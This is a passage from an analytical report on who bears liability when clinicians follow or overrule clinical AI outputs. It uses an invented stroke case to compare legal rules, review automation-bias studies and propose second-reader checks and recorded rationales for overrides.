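According to Lawton and colleagues, a claim against a clinician needs less evidence than one against a developer, and the employer's vicarious liability ensures that someone can pay. A clinician found liable in England can ask a court to make the developer contribute, but must first show that the developer was also liable. The developer may also have excluded such claims by contract. Tom Lawton, who leads work on clinical AI at Bradford's hospitals, declared in the article's competing interests that he is "a potential liability sink".

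The idea resembles the moral crumple zone, which Elish described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human may absorb the blame, protecting the technology's reputation. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on how years of automation had left them little practice at flying by hand. Lawton and colleagues make a similar point about Tesla collisions in which Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact.

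Matthias identified a different problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People are normally responsible for what they can foresee and control. The maker of a machine that learns can't predict everything it will do, and the operator can't control it fully, so there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame. Pressure to fill this gap may create a crumple zone, where the wrong person is blamed because they were closest to the patient.

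Even if morality has no answer to Matthias's gap, the law can make a company pay for injuries it could not have foreseen in detail, on the ground that the company chose to sell the product and profited from it. Product liability already works roughly this way.

The stroke radiologist is only partly a liability sink. The software was right, and the radiologist could look at the scan again, but had no control over how little the flag explained or how often it was wrong. The doctor who withdrew life support fits the description better, because that doctor had no equivalent image to check the prediction against.

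To reduce the problem, Lawton and colleagues suggest that the software could predict the results of each treatment, or highlight the data that mattered most, without recommending anything. They think clinicians could more comfortably accept liability for decisions they understood and controlled. They say most radiology software already works this way, pointing to areas and possible diagnoses and leaving the report to the radiologist. A flag reading only "abnormal" gives the radiologist much less to work with.

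### Liability according to control and knowledge

On 13 October 2026 the AMA proposed dividing responsibility among those who had some control over the outcome. Its framework covers agentic AI, which can carry out clinical tasks with some independence. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the framework assigns accountability by each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

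A separate liability framework from the AMA followed on 29 October. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that it divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets contract clauses that require others to indemnify the vendor. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026).

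The table applies the four tests from the first framework to the stroke case, although the stroke software is not agentic.

| Test | Radiologist | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Signs the report | Chooses the software and the night staffing | Decides what the flag tells users |
| Control | How carefully to read the scan | Display, settings and workload | Design and updates |
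| Knowledge of the risks | The scan, and perhaps an impression of recent false alarms | Staff complaints, and local error rates if it measures them | Test results and complaints from all its customers |
| Ability to prevent harm | Look again or ask a colleague | Require a further check after an overruled flag | Mark the suspicious area |

The best argument for dividing the loss is that each party could have done something the others could not. But working out the division is expensive, because the patient may need a radiologist, a software engineer and an expert in hospital management to prove what each of the three could have done.

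Tying liability to knowledge could also reward a company for not monitoring its product, because a developer that never measured its false alarms could plead ignorance. Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. Unnecessary monitoring does waste money, but the liability test has to include what each party should have known.

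Without a recorded rationale, it is harder to tell how much the radiologist's own judgment, the display or earlier false alarms contributed to the decision. A court could fill such gaps by presuming that a missing record would have counted against whoever should have kept it: the radiologist for the reason, the hospital for the display and the developer for the software version. Without such a presumption, the patient bears the consequences of the others' poor records.

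Medical Protection called in June 2026 for reform of the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, which it says leaves AI software outside product liability. Phillips reports that, according to the organisation, doctors risk a negligence claim if they reject good AI advice and a damages claim if they follow bad advice. If the software counted as a product, the kidney patient could sue its developer without proving negligence.

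But changing the definition alone would not be enough. Lawton and colleagues point out that under the Act, a product's safety is judged at the time of supply, so a later update or further learning might not count, and that producers have a defence based on the state of scientific knowledge. Phillips explains that the expert UK Jurisdiction Taskforce prefers to rely on negligence because courts can adapt it to the facts of each case. That flexibility depends on having the facts, which are not available in the stroke case. Product liability wouldn't help much there either, because the flag was correct.

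### Protection for physicians who overrule AI

On 9 November 2026, the AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, voted to seek laws that would protect physicians from liability for rejecting an AI tool's advice or not using the tool, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The policy would make the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable when a defective product harms a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants protection for physicians who use AI as intended, compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, and liability for organisations when a product they require causes harmful errors.

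An earlier AMA policy, described in Nashville Medical News' *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice*, already assigned liability to anyone who required the use of AI. But the AMA had also said that physicians' liability should follow "current legal approaches", as Medical Economics reported. Protecting physicians from liability for rejecting AI would change those approaches.

The mock-juror experiments are a good argument for this proposal. Participants were harsher on a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had caught, and fear of that reaction could push doctors to defer to software, even though regulators keep a clinician involved to provide independent judgement. The AMA gives the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. A physician who suspects something is missing but can't check the inputs needs to be free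 to reject the recommendation.

This protection could leave no one liable to the stroke patient, unless the hospital or developer was at fault in some other way. The radiologist declined to follow the flag, so the new law might bar a claim against the radiologist. The flag was correct, so there may be no defective product either.

How often that happened would depend on the law's wording. A narrow version would stop a patient from using the radiologist's disagreement with the AI as evidence of negligence, but leave the radiologist liable for misreading the scan. The stroke patient could still win if a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed without any flag. But a patient whose bleed was easy to miss at first and visible on a second look would lose, because the flag was the reason to look again.

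A broad version of the law would bar any claim arising from a physician's decision to reject AI advice. If it also protected physicians who followed the software as intended, they could hardly be liable for any decision involving AI. Legislators would be unlikely to accept this.

The law would also have to address employers' liability. A hospital is vicariously liable only if its employee was negligent, so if the law declared that overruling AI is not negligence, the patient could lose the claim against the hospital as well. If the law instead only barred patients from suing the physician personally, the hospital could remain liable, and the physician's position would be close to that of an NHS doctor under the existing indemnity.

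### Whether protection should require a recorded reason

The argument for giving legal protection to a physician who overrules AI is that independent judgement is valuable, so it is reasonable to ask for evidence that the physician exercised it. Unconditional protection would treat a radiologist who read the scan properly the same as one who dismissed the AI's flag without really looking, even though a bleed was about five times as likely in the second case in the earlier calculation.

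Protecting radiologists whether or not they write a note would also discourage them from writing one, because a note can help the patient's side and would bring them no legal benefit. Patients would lose some protection from error as well as compensation. The emergency physician would be less likely to learn about the disagreement before ordering t-PA, and the hospital would be less likely to discover that its staff had stopped trusting the software.

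The Becker's Hospital Review article proposes holding clinicians accountable for documenting when they rely on or override AI, and having them log a brief rationale for each override. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) asks physicians who depart from a recommended treatment to document why. Three days after the AMA's vote, the AMA and FSMB published the proceedings of a joint forum that set priorities for oversight, liability and training, as announced in *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (cfelixcpa, 2026). Coordination matters because a law that blocks a patient's claim would not necessarily stop a medical board from disciplining the same physician over the record.

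The condition is open to reasonable objections. The stroke radiologist had only minutes, and a competent doctor might lose protection by treating the patient before recording a reason. Hospitals could also add a button that inserts "AI output reviewed, clinical judgement applied" into every report, which would earn protection without showing any judgement. Even a specific reason can be careless, since a radiologist might attribute a finding to an old scar without checking whether the patient had one.

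A legislature could meet most of these objections by giving the note a limited effect. If the radiologist recorded a reason specific to the patient before learning the outcome, the court would not treat the disagreement with the AI as evidence of negligence in itself. Without such a note, the court could consider the disagreement along with the other evidence. In an emergency, the radiologist could be allowed to add the reason later in the shift. The patient could sue over a careless reading with or without a note.

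### Making the hospital pay

Enterprise liability makes an organisation responsible for injuries that arise from its activities, whoever worked on the case. *Enterprise Medical Liability and the Evolution of the American Health Care System* (Abraham and Weiler, 1994) argued for making hospitals liable for malpractice by all their doctors, including those they don't employ. The patient would still have to prove negligent care but would have only one defendant. The stroke patient wouldn't need to show whether the radiologist or the emergency physician was responsible for the t-PA, or whether the radiologist was an employee.

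The House of Commons Health and Social Care Committee proposed a larger change for England in *NHS Litigation Reform* (2022). An independent body would compensate patients when correct procedures were not followed and the system failed, without proof that a clinician or hospital was negligent. Under the present NHS indemnity, the radiologist does not pay the compensation, but a claim usually still depends on finding that someone was negligent. Lawton and colleagues think a system-based model might be better for patients and clinicians.

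The hospital is well placed to prevent a repeat, because it can change the display, the staffing and the rule for checking overruled flags. It can also buy enough insurance to cover a $4 million award. If it pays regardless of the radiologist's reason for the decision, the radiologist has less to fear from explaining what happened.

But an organisation that pays for every mistake will want more control over its doctors. After seeing the mock-juror results, an insurer might press a hospital to make its radiologists follow every flag. Patients with blocked arteries would then go without t-PA because of false alarms. California's new law on independent judgement would limit such pressure there. Hospitals would also object to paying for faults in software they can't inspect, and would need a right to recover money from the developer.

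The effect on records depends on what the patient must prove. If the patient must prove that the system failed, the lack of a recorded reason could be evidence of failure, provided the hospital's procedures required one. The hospital would then have a financial incentive to make recording easy and to check that it happens, but also an incentive to write procedures that require little.

### Paying from a no-fault fund

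New Zealand has had a general no-fault scheme since 1974. The Accident Compensation Corporation pays for treatment, rehabilitation and up to 80% of lost earnings, and the injured person generally can't sue for compensatory damages. The scheme covers an injury caused by treatment unless it was a necessary part or ordinary consequence of that treatment. The patient doesn't have to identify a negligent doctor, and the health professional who lodges the claim might be the defendant in most other countries.

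The stroke patient would have a good claim in New Zealand, because giving a clot-dissolving drug to someone with a bleed caused additional injury. A claim is harder for a patient harmed because staff failed to do something. The New Zealand Court of Appeal held in *Adlam* (2017) that a failure to provide treatment implies some departure from a standard, so even a no-fault claim can depend on what a competent doctor would have done.

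A government could instead create a fund only for injuries involving AI, much as the US vaccine injury programme draws on a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents. If one injury like the stroke patient's occurred for every 200,000 scans the software analysed, a charge of $20 per scan would raise the $4 million. Lawton and colleagues discuss a related proposal by Smith and Fotheringham, in which clinicians and developers would pool the risk through insurance, with contributions based on actuarial estimates.

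A separate AI fund would have to decide which injuries involve AI. The stroke software gave the right answer, and the injury followed because the radiologist's decision contradicted it. If the radiologist dismissed the flag because of earlier false alarms, the AI contributed to the injury. If the radiologist never noticed the flag, the same injury might have happened without the software. Because the radiologist recorded no reason, the patient's eligibility would be disputed. A general scheme like New Zealand's avoids this dispute because the same rules apply whether or not AI was involved.

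No-fault payment can both encourage and discourage record-keeping. Clinicians can be more candid when an explanation won't lead to a damages claim, though they may still fear discipline. But the patient gets paid without anyone finding out why the radiologist overruled the AI's flag, so nobody has a financial incentive to record the reason. A fund could restore that incentive by charging hospitals more if they repeatedly submit claims without adequate records.

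### The same award under each rule

The table again uses the invented $4 million award, with an independent radiologist and fault divided 50% to the radiologist, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the developer. It assumes that everyone can pay and that the protection rules bar the whole claim against the radiologist. It omits a no-fault fund because such a fund would pay set benefits, usually smaller than the damages from a successful lawsuit.

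| Rule (millions of dollars) | Radiologist | Hospital | Developer | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deciding clinician pays | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Control and knowledge | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Overruling protected, radiologist's share not spread | 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Overruling protected, radiologist's share spread | 0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| The hospital pays | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

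In the third row, protecting the radiologist costs the patient $2 million. In the fourth, the hospital and developer pay twice as much for the same faults, so they would probably oppose the law.

These shares also affect who would pay to prevent the next injury. Suppose the software's failure to mark the suspicious area leads to one such injury a year across ten hospitals, and adding the mark would prevent it for $1 million a year. The change is worth making because each injury causes a $4 million loss. But a developer that bears 20% of the loss would save only $800,000 a year, so it would have no financial reason to make the change unless its share were more than 25%.

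If the hospitals bear the whole loss, each would pay an average of $400,000 a year, which is too little to justify buying the improvement alone. Together they would save $4 million, so hospitals that buy their software jointly could afford to make the mark a condition of the contract.

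## Whether one clinician is enough of a check

Regardless of who pays for the stroke patient's injury, software will still give an output for the next patient and one clinician will decide what to do with it. Regulators keep the clinician in that role to catch the software's mistakes, but in the stroke case the clinician made the mistake and nobody was in place to catch it.

### The argument against a single failsafe

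Medical Protection (2025) gives the usual reason for having a clinician supervise and sign off AI outputs: people bring professional judgement. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this "clinician in the loop" model, which medicine borrowed from engineering, moves responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors and can't serve as a failsafe. It depends on what they call a "fragile assumption", that clinicians can look after patients and also reliably detect and correct the errors of complex software. Agreeing is also less work than disagreeing. An endocrinologist who accepts a false warning about a thyroid nodule orders a biopsy, while one who overrules it has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not ordering one.

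HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) summarises a Lancet article by Abulibdeh and colleagues, who argue that human review often becomes cursory approval under time pressure. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that when a model is rarely wrong, clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few errors it makes.

Some failures are also invisible to anyone who sees one patient at a time. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. As Sánchez reports, a later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor could correctly reject every false alert and still have no way of noticing the cases the model missed.

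Davy van de Sande and two co-authors agree that a clinician's presence is not enough, but they think human judgement can protect patients under the right conditions. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, the clinician must know the system, have time to assess its output and the authority to challenge it, and be able to intervene in practice. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that the clinician must be able to work safely when the system is unavailable. The stroke radiologist had the authority and ability to act, but little time and little idea of what the system had found.

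One clinician can be a useful check without catching every error. In the earlier calculation, the software missed five of the 100 bleeds, and a radiologist who read independently caught 4.5 of those five. The disagreement is over whether clinicians still read that well when software is advising them.

If one clinician isn't enough of a check, one option is to let the software decide alone. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cites similar results but concedes that such tests don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a doctor's article in the Hindustan Times, cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI did seven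 percentage points better than clinicians alone, though fewer than half of the human-AI teams beat both the human alone and the AI alone.

According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), Nicholson Price, who co-wrote the scheme of eight liability scenarios, wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited oversight roles for now, with training and monitoring. Eventually, he wants them to evaluate some AI as a tool that works without constant supervision. The stroke software is a poor candidate for that, since nearly half of its flags were false in the earlier calculation.

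### What happens when the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Researchers measure it by giving clinicians a mix of right and wrong advice and comparing how they perform.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten NHS breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI missed 14 cancers and wrongly flagged 14 normal scans.

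In the radiography experiment reported in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (2025), participants gave a diagnosis before seeing AI feedback and could change it afterwards. The largest effects come from an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez describes, with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The first ten AI suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

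| Participants and task | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 27 radiologists: least experienced | 79.7% rated correctly | 19.8% rated correctly |
| 27 radiologists: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 27 radiologists: most experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Radiography, all participants | Accuracy rose 13.4 points after the feedback | Fell 4.8 points |
| Radiography, students only | Rose 13.0 points | Fell 9.6 points |
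| Ten NHS readers, cancers the AI missed | Does not apply | Found 39%, against 71% without AI |
| Ten NHS readers, normal scans the AI flagged | Does not apply | Cleared 39%, against 21% without AI |

The radiologists in Dratsch's study were following made-up suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, and those suggestions were wrong far more often than software in clinical use. The figures show that even very experienced readers can be misled, but not how often this happens in a working hospital.

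The NHS readers did worse when the AI missed a cancer but better when it flagged a normal scan. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on a normal mammogram without AI. Only two did so with AI, although the software had placed three prompts on the images. Hall (2026) concludes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that radiologists' scepticism about flags is reasonably well calibrated. That goes too far, because the figures Hall reports cover only false flags. Judging calibration also requires knowing how often readers dismissed correct flags, as the stroke radiologist did.

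Another possible explanation is that the readers called fewer scans suspicious in the second round, which would produce both changes. Everyone read without AI first, so the design can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of a second attempt. The readers also had little experience with AI.

The radiography participants lost much less accuracy than Dratsch's radiologists when the AI was wrong. Having already committed to a diagnosis may have protected them, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to prove it.

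Training doesn't reliably protect clinicians from AI errors. In a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received serious errors in three cases. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, and those exposed to the errors reasoned less accurately. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

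Clinicians may not notice their own automation bias. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe a 2023 experiment in which this bias was associated with nearly half of the errors clinicians made when using AI. The clinicians the researchers interviewed denied that the AI had misled them.

Changing what physicians see alongside AI advice may help more than a training course. In a preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians received ChatGPT recommendations for six cases, three of them with serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged from the assessments of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both additions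 together, so either one might account for the gain.

A clinician's unaided skill may also decline with regular use of AI. Sánchez cites a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, whose rate of finding precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their centres introduced it. The study covered only the three months before and the three months after, and a change in the patients could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, a radiologist who normally reads with AI will become a weaker check on it each year.

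### How the form of the advice affects clinicians

*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes mock consultations from the Shared CAIRE project, which compared ways of presenting AI advice. NHS clinicians advised actors playing patients on whether to start insulin or have a caesarean. Each clinician worked through three scenarios, using three forms of support chosen at random from six. The six were no AI, a recommendation alone, a recommendation with supporting information, information alone, and two versions in which the AI talked with the patient. The team wrote the AI's output in advance.

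Clinicians generally preferred to get information, such as the risk that a scar in the womb would tear during labour, without a recommendation. They worried that a recommendation did not account for what the patient wanted or made a difficult choice look simple. They found it especially uncomfortable to disagree with the tool. One doctor who did so described "feeling a lack of confidence" for the rest of the consultation. Another noted that the AI could also reinforce a decision that was already wrong.

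Lawton and colleagues conclude that hospitals should avoid tools that make recommendations until product liability law changes. They also want hospitals to tell clinicians how to handle a disagreement, and to stop presenting AI as something like a senior colleague.

What clinicians prefer may not make them more accurate. Their preference came partly from fear of liability, and the project's funder, the MPS Foundation, has links to Medical Protection, which defends doctors. Leaving out the recommendation is not enough either, because the project found that clinicians distrust an output with too little information behind it, and the stroke flag had almost none.

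Lawton and colleagues warn that a hospital can turn a diagnostic tool into a recommender by linking its output to a fixed protocol. A rule that automatically blocks t-PA after any flagged scan would do this, even if the screen still showed only "abnormal".

### Decisions that already need two people

Some irreversible medical decisions already require two doctors. In the United Kingdom, the professional code for confirming brain death calls for two doctors with more than five years' registration, at least one of them a consultant, and two complete sets of tests. German transplant law requires two doctors to examine the patient independently. California requires a second physician to confirm the death independently, although national US guidance accepts a single examiner for an adult.

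In Great Britain, the Abortion Act 1967 normally requires two doctors to certify in good faith that an abortion meets one of the legal grounds. One doctor is enough when the abortion is immediately necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury to her health. If there is no time to complete the certificate first, the doctor must complete it within 24 hours afterwards. A hospital could use the same structure for the stroke case by normally requiring two people, allowing one in a real emergency, and requiring a record soon afterwards.

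In the NHS breast screening programme, two readers normally interpret each set of mammograms because a single reader misses some cancers. A third reader or a panel settles disagreements. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads a screening mammogram.

The EU AI Act also has a two-person rule, but it applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, and not to treatment. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some policing, migration and border uses. When the Act's rules for medical devices start to apply, they will require only one person to oversee a stroke flag. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* explains that Article 26(2) makes the hospital assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority.

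### When AI replaces the second reader

The best evidence on removing a second clinician comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 participants. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, AI scored each examination from 1 to 10, and one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 while two read those that scored 10. The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings than the standard group.

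| Outcome, as reported by Sánchez | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screening rounds, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial results in the second row, published in 2026, are the most reassuring. If the single readers had been missing dangerous cancers, more cancers should have appeared before the next screening round. The rate of these cancers was slightly lower, but the difference could be due to chance, and the trial showed only that AI-supported reading was no worse on this measure. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer or whether screening found cancers that would never have caused harm, and it tested only one product in one national programme.

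MASAI is therefore evidence against requiring two people for every decision, and it supports using software to choose which cases get a second person. Applying that result to the stroke case requires caution, because an abnormal mammogram leads to more tests, while a normal head scan can lead directly to t-PA. The trial also assigned a second reader because of a high score, whereas the stroke patient needed one because the radiologist had disagreed with the flag.

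### What a second reader would catch

In the earlier calculation, the radiologist overruled about 98 flags per 1,000 scans, and 9.5 of those patients had a bleed. Suppose a second radiologist reads all 98 scans, misses 10% of the bleeds independently of the first, and wrongly reports a bleed on 2% of the scans without one. The second radiologist catches 8.6 of the 9.5 bleeds. The risk of a bleed is 9.7% among all 98 patients but 1.1% among those whom both radiologists clear, which is below the invented 4.8% threshold for giving the drug.

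In practice, two radiologists' misses won't be independent, because a bleed that one of them missed is probably faint. Knowing the first radiologist's conclusion makes the second even more likely to repeat the miss. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same wrong advice labeled as coming from either AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. A second radiologist who knows that a colleague saw no bleed has received the same kind of advice.

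The miss rates in this table are also invented.

| Share of the 9.5 bleeds that the second reader misses | Bleeds caught | Bleeds left | Risk after both readers see no bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, fully independent | 8.6 | 0.95 | 1.1% |
| 30%, because the bleeds are faint | 6.7 | 2.9 | 3.2% |
| 50%, because the reader also knows the first conclusion | 4.8 | 4.8 | 5.2% |
| 80%, because the reader nearly always agrees | 1.9 | 7.6 | 8.1% |

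In the last two rows, the drug would still do more harm than good on average, even though two radiologists have signed. The second reader has to catch at least 55% of the bleeds to bring the risk down to the threshold. Hiding the first reader's conclusion from the second takes almost no effort and could raise the second reader's catch rate to that level.

If rereading a scan takes three minutes (an invented figure), rereading 98 scans takes just under five hours per 1,000 patients, or about 34 minutes for each bleed caught. Rereading all 892 scans that the first radiologist reported as free of a bleed would take nearly 45 hours. The extra 40 hours would increase the number of bleeds an independent reader catches only from 8.6 to 9.0, because the software and the first radiologist already agreed on the additional scans.

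When the second reader reports a bleed, it is real about 83% of the time. The emergency physician should therefore hold the t-PA until a third reader or another scan settles the disagreement. False alarms would delay treatment for about two patients per 1,000.

The second reading need not delay everyone else. In the invented timeline, the radiologist signed the report at 02:11:30, more than 14 minutes before the drug was started at 02:26. If the scan went automatically to a second radiologist as soon as the first one signed, the second could finish while staff prepared the drug. Software can also save time elsewhere. Sánchez cites a trial in four US stroke centres where automatic detection of blocked arteries, combined with group messaging, led to clot removal starting about 11 minutes earlier.

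### Choosing a safeguard

A hospital should start by listing the treatments and decisions whose harm it can't undo, then mark those that decision support could influence. The list will probably be short. It should include discharges and decisions to withhold treatment as well as operations and drugs.

For each item, the hospital then decides what triggers a check. In the stroke case, the obvious trigger is disagreement between the clinician and the software, which a computer can detect when the radiologist tries to sign "no bleed" on a flagged scan. Other triggers are a software score close to its cut-off, a clinician who is unsure, and missing data, such as absent slices in a scan or a risk score calculated without a blood test. For these triggers to work, the software has to show its uncertainty and the quality of its data and record disagreements, as the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence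 in Neurology* recommends.

A check required only when the surgeon's decision differs from the software's advice would not have helped the patient who lost a healthy kidney, because the two matched. When there is time, the hospital should check every case of this kind, regardless of the software's advice.

The choice of safeguard depends on the error the hospital is trying to catch:

- **A first read without AI** protects against following wrong advice or relaxing because the software found nothing. It needs no extra staff, and mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who worked this way. But the same person makes the final decision, so it is a weaker protection against a blind spot. The system must also save the first opinion before it reveals the output.
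- **A second clinician** can catch the first one's mistake, but only by examining the evidence before learning the first conclusion.
- **A pause** helps only if something new can arrive during it, such as a test result. Waiting an hour to look at the same scan with the same information mostly wastes the patient's time.

For the running examples, a hospital might choose as follows.

| Irreversible step | Trigger | Safeguard |
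|---|---|---|
| Giving t-PA | "No bleed" on a flagged scan, or an incomplete scan | A second radiologist reads the scan while staff prepare the drug |
| Removing a kidney | Every case | The surgeon records an opinion before seeing the rating, then gets a biopsy or a second specialist's opinion |
| Withdrawing life support | Every case | A second doctor examines the patient without seeing the prediction, and both wait until sedatives have worn off |
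| Discharging a patient with chest pain | A score near the cut-off, a missing test, or a doctor who doubts the score | A pause for a repeat blood test, then a senior doctor if doubt remains |

### Emergencies and night cover

The emergency exception should be narrow enough that being busy doesn't qualify. One workable rule would let a single clinician proceed if nobody qualified can respond within ten minutes and waiting longer would probably harm the patient more than the check could help. The radiologist must also tell the emergency physician directly that the software flagged the scan, because the physician makes the final decision about the drug.

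With the same invented figures as before, a check prevents enough harm to justify a substantial delay. Giving t-PA to the whole overruled group does more harm than good. Checking first and treating the patients whom both radiologists clear is better than withholding the drug from everyone, as long as the delay removes less than about 78% of the drug's benefit. A ten-minute delay should rarely remove close to that much, though an hour's delay might for a patient near the end of the treatment window.

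When a clinician uses the exception, the second reading should still happen afterward. For a stroke, staff usually give a tenth of the t-PA dose at once and the rest over an hour. If a second radiologist finds the bleed 14 minutes after the drug starts, the nurse can stop the infusion with about two-thirds of the dose still in the bag. Tenecteplase, a newer clot-dissolving drug, is a single injection that can't be stopped partway, so a hospital that uses it has a stronger reason to finish the second reading before treatment.

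A hospital that reads ten of these scans a night would need about one second reading, so several hospitals could share one remote radiologist for night cover, provided that person can open the images immediately and has a phone number for the emergency department. A second reader who is asleep at home without access to the images doesn't meet the ten-minute rule. The hospital should test the arrangement by calling the second reader at three in the morning.

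### When the second signature becomes a formality

In 2012 the Care Quality Commission, which inspects healthcare in England, found evidence at 14 NHS trusts that doctors had signed abortion certificates before anyone knew which patients they would be for. The forms had two signatures, but one of the doctors had signed without considering the patient.

A second reader can drift towards the same thing without meaning to cut corners. The first radiologist may be more senior, the scans may arrive in batches, and each reader may count on the other to catch a mistake. Boredom also matters. If the hospital sends only scans on which the first radiologist overruled the software's flag, an independent second reader will report a bleed on about one in ten, often enough to make the task feel worthwhile. If it also sends the scans that both the software and the first radiologist cleared, the second reader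 will find one real bleed in about 1,800 of them.

The hospital can treat a disagreement rate well below the expected one as a warning. With the figures above, there is only about a 4% chance of seeing no disagreements in 30 consecutive second readings. Sánchez proposes a similar way to track how often clinicians override software, but cautions that a rate near zero can also mean that the software is accurate or the cases are easy. The hospital should therefore investigate a low rate and look at other signs before it accuses anyone.

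One of those signs is timing. If a log shows a reader opening and signing scans within eight seconds, night after night, the reader is probably not giving them a real second reading. The hospital can test this more directly by adding old scans with known bleeds to the second reader's queue, with the staff's general agreement and safeguards that keep the results out of real patients' records. If the reader finds nine out of ten bleeds when the first conclusion is hidden but five out of ten when shown a first conclusion of "no bleed", the difference measures how much the second reader relies on the first.

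The software needs the same attention. Paola Clauser, in an editorial on the mammography experiment quoted by Hall, advises each institution to test its AI regularly on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients. She warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to good software may overlook a change after an update. If an update changes how often the software flags scans, it also changes how often the second reader is called, so the hospital should recalculate the expected disagreement rate each time.

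## Recording the reason at the time of the decision

A second radiologist may catch a bleed that the first one missed, but the emergency physician, the hospital and any later investigator still need to know why the first one overruled the flag. The logs can't supply that reason, so the radiologist has to record it at the time. NHS Resolution's *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* advises organisations to document any reasons for following or overriding AI recommendations, but it does not specify what the record should contain.

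### The smallest useful record

The record should let an outsider, such as a radiologist from another hospital, judge the decision without interviewing anyone. Seven fields are enough. The entries below come from a version of the stroke case in which the radiologist rechecked the scan after seeing the flag.

| Field | Who fills it in | Entry in the stroke case |
|---|---|---|
| Output and model version | Software | "Abnormal", version 3.1 |
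| What the screen showed, and when | Software | Flag beside the scan from 02:09:10 |
| Followed or overruled | Clinician | Overruled as a sign of bleeding |
| Deciding facts | Clinician | No blood on any slice; an old scar might explain the flag |
| Alternative rejected | Clinician | Waiting for a second reader |
| People consulted | Clinician | The emergency physician |
| Time of writing | Software | 02:14 |

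Software should fill in whatever it records more reliably than a person does. A radiologist typing a version number at two in the morning will waste time and sometimes get it wrong. But software can show only that the flag was on the screen, so the radiologist has to mention the flag for anyone to know they read it.

Only the radiologist can say which part of the output they disagreed with. Comparing the flag with the report would not let software work out whether the radiologist overruled it, because this flag meant only "abnormal". A radiologist who reports an old scar and no bleed has agreed that the scan is abnormal but rejected the most dangerous explanation.

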